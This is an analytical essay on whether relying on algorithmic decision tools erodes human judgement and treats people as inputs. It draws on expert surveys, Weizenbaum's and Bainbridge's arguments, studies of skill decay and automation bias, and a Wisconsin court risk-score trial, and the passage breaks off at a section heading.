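# Does reliance on algorithms weaken human judgement, and do algorithmic decisions treat people as inputs?

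## The two worries and where they came from

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person or case made by a computer program, or by a human on a program's recommendation. Banks, employers, benefit offices, parole boards and hospitals now make such decisions. For example, a company advertises an accounting job and receives 400 applications. A program scores each one from 0 to 100 and shows the forty highest to a recruiter, who reads them and invites eight people to interview. One applicant scored 58. She had left work for three years to look after her father, and the program lowered her score for the gap. She gets a standard rejection by email that evening.

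Critics of algorithmic decisions worry about both the recruiter and the applicant. The recruiter used to get practice by reading all 400 applications. Now that the program does most of the sorting, the recruiter may gradually lose the ability to tell a good application from a weak one. The applicant objects that the company treated her as a row in a table, because nobody read about her father and she has nobody to argue with.

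Either problem can occur without the other. A recruiter can keep good judgement at a firm whose software rejects most applicants before anyone reads their applications. A recruiter who can no longer judge an application without software may still meet every applicant and listen to them. But the two problems are connected when a rejected applicant appeals and is offered a human review, because the review can only be as good as the reviewer's own judgement.

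### Terms

In decision support, a program recommends and a human has the final say. The forty applications on the recruiter's screen are handled this way. The other 360 arguably are not, since no human looks at them, even if the company calls the whole system a support tool.

Over-reliance, which researchers also call automation bias, means following a program's advice when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Suppose a program gives a score of 91 to an applicant who lacks the accounting qualification that the post requires. A recruiter who sends an invitation because of the score has over-relied. If the program picks good accountants more often than the recruiter does, the recruiter should usually follow its advice, but it is still over-reliance to follow a mistaken recommendation that a look at the CV would have caught.

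Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Suppose an experienced recruiter has used software to rank applicants for two years. During an outage, the recruiter has to draw up a shortlist without it and does it worse than before. A colleague who joined after the company bought the software may do just as badly, but for a different reason. The software did the work that would have taught them the skill, so they never learned it. Employers can easily overlook this failure to acquire a skill because they have no earlier, better performance to compare with.

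Over-reliance and deskilling can each occur without the other. A recruiter with good judgement can over-rely on a program when tired, and someone who works with a very accurate program may lose a skill over several years without ever over-relying on it.

The word "algorithm" covers very different programs. A simple scoring rule adds up fixed points, say two for a relevant degree and one for each year of experience up to five, and the recruiter could redo the sum by hand. A trained statistical model gets its weights from past cases. Its developers feed it thousands of old applications, with a record of whom the company hired and who stayed, and a procedure adjusts the weights until the scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model can have so many weights that no one can explain in plain terms why an applicant scored 58. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model,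 a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. The recruiter pastes in a CV, asks whether to interview the applicant and gets a paragraph of fluent reasons.

Research on the two worries covers all of these programs, and a result for one may not hold for another. A recruiter has much more to examine in a paragraph of reasons than in a bare number, but the paragraph may also persuade the recruiter, even if its reasons had nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

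### What experts feared in 2016

Both worries reached a wide public in February 2017 with *Code-Dependent*, a report by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina. The two had invited nearly 8,000 experts and interested members of the public to answer questions online between 1 July and 12 August 2016, including whether the overall effect of algorithms on individuals and society would be positive or negative. Of the 1,302 respondents, 38% expected the positives to outweigh the negatives, 37% expected the reverse and 25% expected an even split.

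Some 728 people explained their answers, and the researchers grouped the explanations under seven themes. Elon University's *Code-Dependent*, a shorter summary, lists hopeful themes about better problem-solving alongside bias, unemployment and the need for oversight. The third theme, "Humanity and human judgment are lost when data and predictive modeling become paramount", contains both worries.

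The argument that people become an "input" starts from who pays for the software. Respondents said that companies and governments commission algorithms to raise efficiency or profit, and that a person matters to the calculation only as far as he or she affects those totals. An anonymous community advocate called human resources "an input in a business equation". A political scientist compared algorithms to typecasting, because the program holds a snapshot of someone's behaviour and offers a very limited view of the individual. Someone else said that large systems badly handle situations that fit no standard criteria, such as that of the applicant with the three-year gap. Another respondent predicted that software would distance managers from their decisions, so that they could plausibly deny responsibility for the outcome. These complaints call for different remedies, because better data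 might help with typecasting but would not stop a manager from using the score to deny responsibility.

A senior IT analyst described human judgement declining in stages. People use algorithms for convenience without knowing how they work, lose their understanding, then lose the ability to do without the program, and end up letting "the robots decide". Amali De Silva-Mitchell, a futurist, predicted "a loss in complex decision-making skills of the masses". Comments like these were mostly about the general public's everyday choices and seldom about the decisions of recruiters, judges or doctors. They also combine the roles of the two people in the hiring example, since someone who lets a program choose their news is both the person deciding and the person the program profiled.

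The most useful disagreement was over human discretion. Masha Falkov, an artist, thought American health care was bearable only because individuals inside it quietly rebelled, such as doctors who fought to get their patients medicine and insurance staff who risked their jobs to let a treatment through. Daniel Berleant, an author on the human future, took nearly the opposite view in *Will Algorithms Erode Our Decision-Making Skills?*, an NPR news story on LAist. Berleant argued that human advisers and managers have hidden agendas, and that algorithms are less prone to them, so their output stays closer to its intended goals. Both could be right. An insurance clerk who is free to make an exception for a sick patient is also free to make one for a friend, and a company that replaces the clerk with a program gives up both kinds of exception.

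These results do not measure the opinion of experts or the public, let alone the effects of algorithms. The sample was not random, because Pew and Elon began with a list of experts, many of them from earlier rounds, and encouraged recipients to pass the link on. About 80% of respondents placed themselves in North America, and more than half stayed anonymous. Pew warned that the results cannot be generalised to any other population (its 2018 survey of US adults is a better source on public opinion). The one-point gap between optimists and pessimists is therefore not evidence of what experts in general think, and even a large gap would only have shown what respondents predicted. The question was also so broad that a respondent could be certain that algorithms would dull people's judgement and still choose the positive answer because of better medicine. The NPR story nevertheless described the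 loss of human judgement as one of the report's "conclusions", when Pew had found only that a group of people expected it.

One respondent, Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, raised a difficulty that more data of this kind could not fix. He thought that algorithmic advice and decisions do risk depriving people of "something fundamental about our humanity". But he added that because "human" is a contested concept, it is hard to make a persuasive case for when humanity has diminished, or how much harm each loss brings. An obvious way to test the worry about skill is to take the program away and count the recruiter's mistakes, but there is no test everyone would accept for whether the program wronged the applicant. Someone who thinks that respect for a person means hearing her story will find a wrong in the rejection email, while someone who thinks it means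 judging everyone by the same standard may find none, and may even prefer the program to a recruiter with favourites.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had made versions of both arguments forty years earlier. He had come to the United States at thirteen as a refugee from Nazi Germany, and had helped to automate cheque processing for the Bank of America before he became a critic of his field. He began to turn critical because of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how it scanned each typed sentence for keywords, ranked them and applied a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply. A sentence containing "everybody" might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program understood nothing of what people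 typed, but they confided in it anyway, and Weizenbaum was startled at how deeply they became involved.

Weizenbaum set out his concerns in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). By calculation he meant reasoning that follows from logic alone and can have only one outcome, whereas judgement takes in what someone ought to do. He argued that computers acquire their knowledge of the world differently from human beings, so their intelligence must remain alien to human intelligence in some human affairs.

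Weizenbaum's objection did not depend on how intelligent computers were, and it would have applied even to an accurate parole program. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he answered a hostile review by McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, with a line from his book: he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. In a passage that Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right, but ought not to be given such tasks because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

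The passage weakens its argument, though, by ending with the advice that, since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" implies that the objection would lapse if a machine might one day become wise and did, which conflicts with the earlier "always and necessarily". His remarks about alien intelligence suggest he meant that the objection holds however good the machine becomes, because it has not lived a human life. That argument is more durable but harder to support with evidence.

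Weizenbaum's worry about decision-makers chiefly concerned institutions. He wrote that society had brought in computer systems to "help" people make analyses and decisions, and that those systems had since outgrown their users' understanding and become indispensable. Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, an essay written after his death in 2008, quotes his argument that once an organisation has integrated a computer thoroughly enough, removing it would fatally impair the whole structure. This is a claim about dependence, and a firm can depend on its software even if every employee keeps their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge took up the narrower question of operators' skills in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Dependence matters to applicants too. As early as 1972, Weizenbaum had argued that where no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for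 challenging it.

As for the people being judged, he held that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. His example to McCarthy, which involved no computer, was that surgeons spend years seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, and many come to see everyone that way, themselves included. He accepted that surgeons need some distance while operating, but he wanted them to retain some sense of the patient as a whole person, and he wanted nobody to push patients into seeing themselves as mere objects. The two worries are more closely connected here than in the hiring case, because the habit of treating people as objects also harms the person who has it. But the example makes the problem look less specific to software, since a recruiter with 400 paper forms and one afternoon might treat the applicant's three-year gap as mechanically as the program did.

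McCarthy, by Weizenbaum's account, could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm a cure does matters too. The two men disagreed about whether a good result is enough to justify a treatment. Weizenbaum had no measurement of the harm. He presented the damage to people's image of themselves as his belief, and allowed that others might disagree. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), an MIT colleague set out to collect the book's good points, but thought that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured its important concerns.

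### Later canvassings

Pew and Elon returned to the subject in the summer of 2022, asking experts whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems would be designed to let humans easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56% of the 540 experts who responded expected that they would not and 44% that they would. The sample was again not random, so the split deserves no more weight than the one from 2016, and less than the experts' comments.

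Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, expected programs to support critical decisions without taking them over, because he thought anyone able to develop such software would know how hard it is to replace human judgement. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, gave a reason to doubt that leaving decisions to humans would protect people much. She wrote that studies of how people work with machines show that humans become "pretty lazy" about vigilance and trust the technology too much. If Roff is right, the person with the final say may simply click "accept", and a job applicant would gain little from having a recruiter involved.

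Others considered the applicant's side. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, observed that the people who control automated decisions are not necessarily the people subject to them. Andrew Nachison, who worked for a community reinvestment organisation, thought that new laws might let mortgage applicants see how a program had reached its decision, but that they would still have no say in it. Brad Templeton, an internet pioneer, said that customer-service agents who work from scripts are already "close to robots with little agency of their own", a comparison that recalls Weizenbaum's surgeons. All of them answered some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

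Elon's own centre has since continued the series. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report that the loss of human agency was the greatest worry among 386 experts who responded between December 2025 and February 2026. They mention hiring and loan approvals among the decisions at stake. This sample was not random either.

For the round before that, in early 2025, *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) reports how 301 experts expected life with AI to change a dozen human capacities. On decision-making and problem-solving, 40% expected mostly positive change and 30% mostly negative. Members of the public, whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) also asked, were much more pessimistic, with 16% positive and 48% negative. But on the capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex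 concepts, half of the experts expected mostly negative change and only 21% mostly positive. The experts' two answers could be consistent if they pictured a person working with a program when they rated decision-making, and the person alone when they rated deep thinking. For example, a recruiter could choose better accountants than before with the software, but choose badly without it. The question asked about "humans' capacity and behavior" and did not specify which condition to rate.

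## Why relying on an algorithm might weaken judgement, and how to measure it

Researchers who think that algorithms weaken judgement usually describe a loop that starts with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. In the hiring example, the recruiter hands most of the sorting to the program and so gets less practice. The recruiter also gets less feedback, because when an invited candidate does badly at interview, the mistake is now mostly in the program's score rather than in the recruiter's own judgement. The recruiter's skill then decays, and the recruiter feels less sure about disagreeing with a score and hands even more of the work to the program.

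There is good evidence that people lose skills they stop using, but much less that losing confidence leads them to hand more tasks to an algorithm. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) warn that doctors who lose confidence may depend on AI even where their own expertise is still essential. But of the 22 articles in their systematic review, six were interview studies of people's attitudes and the other sixteen were reviews, essays or opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of concern about deskilling than of deskilling itself. The articles also differed on whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it. If each reinforces the other, both are true, and a study that measures the two at a single moment cannot show which came first.

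### Automation and the hardest cases

The classic version of the argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then watches the machinery and takes over when something goes wrong. A process that has gone wrong is likely to need unusual handling, which takes more skill than average, but the operator's skills have declined during months of watching.

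An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may handle it like a beginner. If they take over and the output swings, they will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have mishandled it.

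Diagnosis suffers too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge thought this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. She reported concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Like the recruiter's newer colleague, those later operators would not acquire the skills in the first place.

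Limiting the operator's job to supervision does not help much. Studies of vigilance found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. If a firm uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human supervisor also has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

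Hiring software similarly leaves the recruiter with the hard cases, such as a foreign qualification, a three-year gap in employment, or an appeal. To judge whether a gap matters, the recruiter needs a sense of how people with gaps usually turn out, which used to come from reading hundreds of ordinary applications. The comparison with a plant is limited, though, because an operator may have seconds or minutes to act, while a recruiter can usually spend an afternoon on a difficult case. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

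She recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, giving them practice on a simulator. She argued that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. For a firm that bought the software to save staff time, this training would use up some of the time saved.

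### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 data points from 53 studies. In a typical study, researchers trained people to a set standard, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. After dropping eleven outliers, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.95 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), which would leave the average person at about the 17th percentile of the group's original scores. The loss was larger for cognitive tasks (1.15), such as solving problems and making decisions, than for physical ones (0.75).

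They summarise the effect of time as a loss that grows from almost nothing on the first day to 1.4 after more than a year, but their detailed results are much less orderly. The average loss was 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, 1.39 after three to six months and 1.27 after more than a year, the last based on three data points. The figures for each period come from different studies with different tasks, not from one group followed over time, so the smaller loss at one to three months probably does not mean that people recovered their skills.

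Other reviews found different rates of skill loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effects from 457 reports, found that people lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. It covers only skills with a physical component, and reading applications hardly has one. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to workplace training, found a smaller average loss (0.38) and no clear linear relationship between loss and the length of disuse.

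These findings don't show how quickly the recruiter's skill would fade. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data points in Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis, and the typical participant had only just learned the skill and then stopped using it completely. A recruiter with ten years' experience who still reads forty applications for each post differs on both counts. Earlier reviews suggest that continuing to practise a skill after first mastering it slows forgetting, although few of the studies in the meta-analysis varied this extra practice. I therefore expect an experienced recruiter's skill to fade more slowly than these averages suggest, but I don't know how much more slowly.

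### Moral judgement

Some of the recruiter's decisions are partly moral, such as whether three years spent looking after her father should count against an applicant for an accounting job. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), the philosopher Vallor argued that people can lose moral skills much as machinists lost economically valuable skills to factory automation. Vallor held that practical wisdom, roughly the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, depends on moral skills, and that automated weapons, new media and social robots could deprive people of practice in them. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, applies the idea to decision-making software, arguing that people who delegate moral decisions will get worse at making them unless they take steps to prevent it.

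A recruiter who reads every application repeatedly has to decide how to treat carers, while one who gets a ranked list may never face that decision because the program has already lowered their scores. After some years, the recruiter using the list may not notice that there was a decision to make, and the loss of skill then harms the applicant as well as the recruiter.

This form of deskilling is much harder to test. A plant operator sees the output swing, but a recruiter who turns someone down unfairly rarely finds out, and no scored test of moral judgement would satisfy everyone. The lack of feedback also weakens the argument somewhat, because if practice improves a skill only when people learn from their mistakes, a recruiter may have made moral decisions for twenty years without getting better at them, or may only have confirmed a prejudice. Vallor thought the loss was not inevitable.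 Market and cultural forces were not pushing technology to build moral skills, in Vallor's view, but it could do so. For example, a hiring program could flag every career gap and ask the recruiter to find out the reason before rejecting anyone, giving the recruiter more moral practice than before.

### A mathematical model of dependence

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, turned the loop into a pair of equations. One variable is competence, c, which measures how well someone performs once the tool is gone. The other is reliance, x, the share of steps that the person hands to the tool. Both run from 0 to 1. With slightly simplified symbols, the first equation is:

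rate of change of c = r(1 − x)(m − c) − μxc

The first half describes learning on the steps people still do themselves, where competence grows towards a ceiling m at a speed set by r. The second half describes forgetting on the steps they hand over, at a speed set by μ. In the other equation, competence feeds back into reliance, which rises when the tool is available and competence has dropped below a threshold, and falls when the tool is unavailable.

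With Krakauer's settings, a well-trained person in the model stays competent until the tool's availability passes a tipping point of 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1. Competence then falls to about 0.07 and recovers only if availability drops below 0.38. Someone who had never learned the skill would end up at the low level at any availability above about 0.38. Two recruiters with identical software could therefore end up with one competent and the other not, because only one had learned to read applications before using it.

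The model assumes that people gain some skill from every step they do themselves and lose some with every step they hand over, however easy or hard the step is. It also assumes that they learn only through the tool, so the limit on their skill depends on how much of the tool's working they can reconstruct. The model therefore leaves out what a recruiter learns from colleagues or old case files.

The equation predicts either a serious loss of competence or hardly any, depending on how fast people learn and forget. Krakauer's simulations set the learning rate, r, at 1 and the forgetting rate, μ, at 1.2. At those rates, if a recruiter always hands over half the steps, competence settles at about 0.45. If the forgetting rate were a tenth of that, 0.12, competence would settle at 0.89.

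The data do not show which is right. Krakauer fitted a smooth forgetting curve to the 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues and estimated that people lose half of a cognitive skill in about 48 days and half of a physical one in about 106. But the underlying averages fluctuate, and the meta-analysis pooled all periods of disuse when comparing cognitive with physical tasks, so the comparison does not show how fast either kind of skill declined. Even with a reliable half-life, calculating the ratio of forgetting to learning would also require measuring the speed of learning.

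A rival model has the same weakness. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimated four rates of forgetting, for students, doctors, drivers and pilots, each from a single observed decline. One adjustable number can always reproduce one observation, and Park and colleagues concede that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". They report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per study session with a rate per month. When their weekly rate for doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy is converted to a monthly one, it is over forty times the monthly rate for pilots. They also accept that nobody has observed the tipping point they hypothesise.

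Researchers could test the models by making a tool steadily more available to a group of people, then less available, and measuring their unaided skill throughout. If skill recovered at the same level of availability where it had fallen, there would be no trap of the kind Krakauer describes. Until someone runs this experiment, 0.87 is not a warning level for any real workplace.

### Four effects of an algorithm

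A firm that wants to know what its software is doing to its recruiters can measure it without knowing the equations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects, each of which compares outcomes at the same point in time under different histories of using the tool:

- The immediate effect, δ (delta), is the change when people who have never had the tool get it for the first time.
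- The habituation effect, Δ (capital delta), is the difference between having had the tool all along and getting it for the first time now.
- The global effect, τ (tau), is the difference between having had the tool all along and never having had it. It equals δ + Δ.
- The skilling effect, λ (lambda), is the difference between having had the tool until now and losing it, and never having had it.

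A negative λ suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that users have learned something from the tool. λ cannot be calculated from the other three, because none of them measures what happens when the tool is removed.

In an invented example, recruiters decide which applications deserve an interview, and a panel of experts has already agreed on the right answers.

| Program on earlier cases? | Program on this case? | Correct decisions |
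|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70, or +8 percentage points. The habituation effect is 76 − 78, or −2, so the global effect is +6. The skilling effect is 66 − 70, or −4. A firm that measured only the global effect would see that the program was useful, but not that its recruiters had become worse at working without it.

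Whether the program is worth having depends partly on how often it is unavailable. Suppose it is unavailable for a share p of cases. The firm loses 4 points on those cases and gains 6 on the rest, so the net effect is 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p. If the program is unavailable for one case in ten, the firm still gains 5 points. The firm breaks even at 60%, and very few firms would keep software that failed that often. On this calculation, the loss from deskilling is real but small.

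However, the calculation leaves out the program's mistakes. Suppose the program by itself gets 75 of 100 applications right. New users wrongly overrule it on 9 of those and catch 12 of its 25 mistakes, which gives the 78% in the table. Habitual users wrongly overrule it on only 2 but catch only 3 mistakes, which gives 76%. Accuracy has dropped by two points, but recruiters now catch about an eighth of the program's mistakes instead of about half. If the program then starts to misread a new kind of foreign degree, nobody will count the degree as missing, and the recruiters will let most of the errors through.

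Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe how a sensible organisation can lose the human skill it needs when an automated checker fails. In their model, human skill helps to detect errors both while the checker works and when it fails, but a better checker reduces what extra skill adds on an ordinary day, so the organisation pays for less of it. This can happen without anyone being lazy or complacent. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the first organisation detects only 21.5% of errors because it had stopped routine practice, while the second detects 75.0%. These figures depend on settings that Gan and Gan chose.

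The formula also treats the cases without the program as ordinary ones. If the program is unavailable mostly for unusual applications, as Bainbridge's argument suggests, accuracy on those cases may be far below 66%. But outages also give people practice. In simulations by Park and colleagues, making a very capable AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised people's long-run skill from 0.13 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A recruiter who had to work without the program in 60% of cases would probably not stay 4 points worse than colleagues for long, so the break-even point is somewhat artificial.

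### Trials that could measure them

Most trials cannot separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 accounted for how people change with repeated exposure.

In one common design, researchers decide at random, case by case, whether to show a recruiter the program's recommendation. Each recruiter makes some decisions with the program and some without, so it may already have influenced how they make the unaided ones, and no recruiter has it all the time. In another common design, some people have the program throughout and others never do. This measures the program's overall effect well, but nobody gains or loses access partway through.

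Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. In a study of twenty recruiters over five rounds of applications, for example, some recruiters would have the program in every round and some in none. Others would start without it and receive it in round two, three, four or five, and the rest would start with it and lose it in one of those rounds. In round three, researchers could estimate the immediate effect by comparing recruiters who have just received the program with those who have not yet had it. They could estimate the habituation effect by comparing recruiters who have had it since the start with those who have just received it, and the skilling effect by comparing recruiters who have just lost it with those who have not yet had it.

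The drawback of the new design is that each comparison uses only some of the recruiters. In one set of simulations, people followed the algorithm more and more over time. If past exposure had a strong influence, the new design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more precisely than case-by-case randomisation did. If the influence was weak, it needed more than about 3,700, and few employers have that many recruiters. Still, the case-by-case design offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects. Both designs are also less reliable if colleagues influence one another, and researchers may then have to randomise whole offices.

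The results of even a well-run trial would need careful interpretation. A negative habituation effect might mean that recruiters had begun to accept everything the program recommended, or that they had grown tired of it and ignored good advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The skilling effect is measured on the first decision after withdrawal, so a brief drop in performance counts as much as a lasting one. It also compares recruiters with colleagues who never had the program, not with their own past performance. If beginners with the program stay at 66% while beginners without it improve from 66% to 70%, λ is −4 although nobody has got worse. Testing recruiters without the program before the trial would help distinguish deskilling from this failure to acquire a skill.

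The trial also has to last long enough for people to forget, and five rounds in one week would be too short. The framework covers a fixed program that gives a single recommendation, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers at length and adapts to each user.

### Can the tool teach?

One reply to the theory is that using a tool can be a form of practice. Krakauer argues that people learn from a tool if they can reproduce its method in their heads, as abacus experts do when they calculate on an imagined abacus. He contrasts a map, which leaves people knowing the area after they put it away, with satellite navigation, which gives instructions without showing how it chose the route. By this test, a recruiter would learn from a simple scoring rule that adds up fixed points, and might well apply it unaided after a month, but would not learn from a trained model that outputs only a score.

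Krakauer expects a chatbot to build skill when users reconstruct and verify its answers and to erode skill when they merely accept them. But a recruiter who carefully studies a chatbot's stated reasons could be learning reasons that had little to do with its answer. Krakauer's classification of tools is only partly empirical. He estimated where each tool belongs because there were no data to calculate it, and a one-year classroom trial of abacus teaching that he cites found no advantage over other methods.

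Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they did not have to think. If so, the features that make software pleasant to use may also stop people from learning from it.

I think this reply refutes the claim that algorithms must weaken judgement. Natali and colleagues also accept that AI can train doctors, for instance through tutoring that adapts to the learner. A hiring program could have recruiters score each application before it shows them its own score, and later show them how the people they hired had done. That would give recruiters more feedback than they ever had with paper applications. But this takes time, and most firms buy such programs so that recruiters can read fewer applications.

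### Is it a loss if nobody needs the skill?

Another reply is that people have always dropped skills that machines made unnecessary, and calculators are the usual example. A recruiter who no longer sorts 400 applications may spend the time on interviews and get better at them. This is compatible with the theory of decay, which doesn't cover what a skill is worth.

Park and colleagues tested a version of this reply in a model where people had two skills and a fixed amount of time. When AI took over one skill and people put all the time they saved into the other, their total ability rose modestly. When AI was good at both skills, people lost both. This result follows largely from the model's assumptions, since people had no third skill to spend the freed time on, but it shows that the reply holds only if some valuable human skill remains in use.

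It also needs a plan for when the tool fails. If hiring software breaks for a day, the firm can wait, so recruiters who are out of practice do little harm, but a hospital often cannot wait. Gan and Gan point out that a promise to retrain staff after a failure does not protect the decisions made before the training takes effect. If staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training needs four periods to take effect, they must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. Staff can maintain their skill by doing the old routine work, but simulations and designed exercises may work as well if they produce the same learning. Regulators already require some practice in a few jobs. For example, a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active.

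Keeping the skill may not be very expensive. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that bears the full harm of its errors can keep enough skill to detect half of them during any disruption. This adds no cost with the two less informative checkers and about 15% with the best one. But an employer that wrongly rejects a good accountant does not bear the full harm, because it hires someone nearly as good while the applicant loses the job. So a firm may correctly conclude that it no longer needs recruiters who can judge an application for themselves, even though an applicant who appeals to a recruiter needs one who can.

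## Controlled experiments on people who rely on AI help

Most experiments on AI help measure how well people make decisions while they have access to the program. In a smaller, newer group of experiments, researchers take the program away and test people on their own. Only the second kind can reveal a loss of skill, but the first kind shows how readily people defer to the program, which is thought to be how the loss begins.

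### Deciding with the program present

Trained people follow bad advice too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among the more experienced. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality program read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Radiologists in a third study made the opposite mistake and gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance.

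*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a recruiter does, this shortfall was 0.27.

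The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (an effect size of 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for people using the AI. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone reached 81% accuracy and the AI 73%, while people using the AI reached 90%.

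Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They did not test this, but if they are right, a recruiter who becomes worse at judging applications also becomes worse at using the software. The averages need some caution because results varied enormously between experiments and, as Margondai and colleagues point out, many of the programs were simple classifiers, mostly older than today's chatbots.

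Showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, offers a possible reason. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that gave this feedback and with losses in those that didn't, though other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, a recruiter is usually in the worse position of seeing the AI's explanations without learning how rejected applicants turned out.

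### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the results only if the case number was even.

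*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 cases, split almost equally between those where the judge had the printout and those where the judge did not. The judge accepted a signed promise in 705 cases with the printout and 705 without it. The printout did have some influence on who got which decision, as the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without it and 75.5% with it.

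Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the extra agreement did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. Nobody can observe what a person would have done on release if the judge demanded bail instead. But because the case number determined which cases came with a printout, the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without one. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble, particularly among non-white arrestees.

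The Dane County judge plainly did not approve every recommendation the program made. These are interim results from one county, so they may not hold elsewhere. However, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

None of these experiments measures a loss of skill. A radiologist can accept a wrong suggestion on one mammogram without having lost the ability to read the next. The court trial would probably have missed any such loss, because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout.

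### Taking the chatbot away

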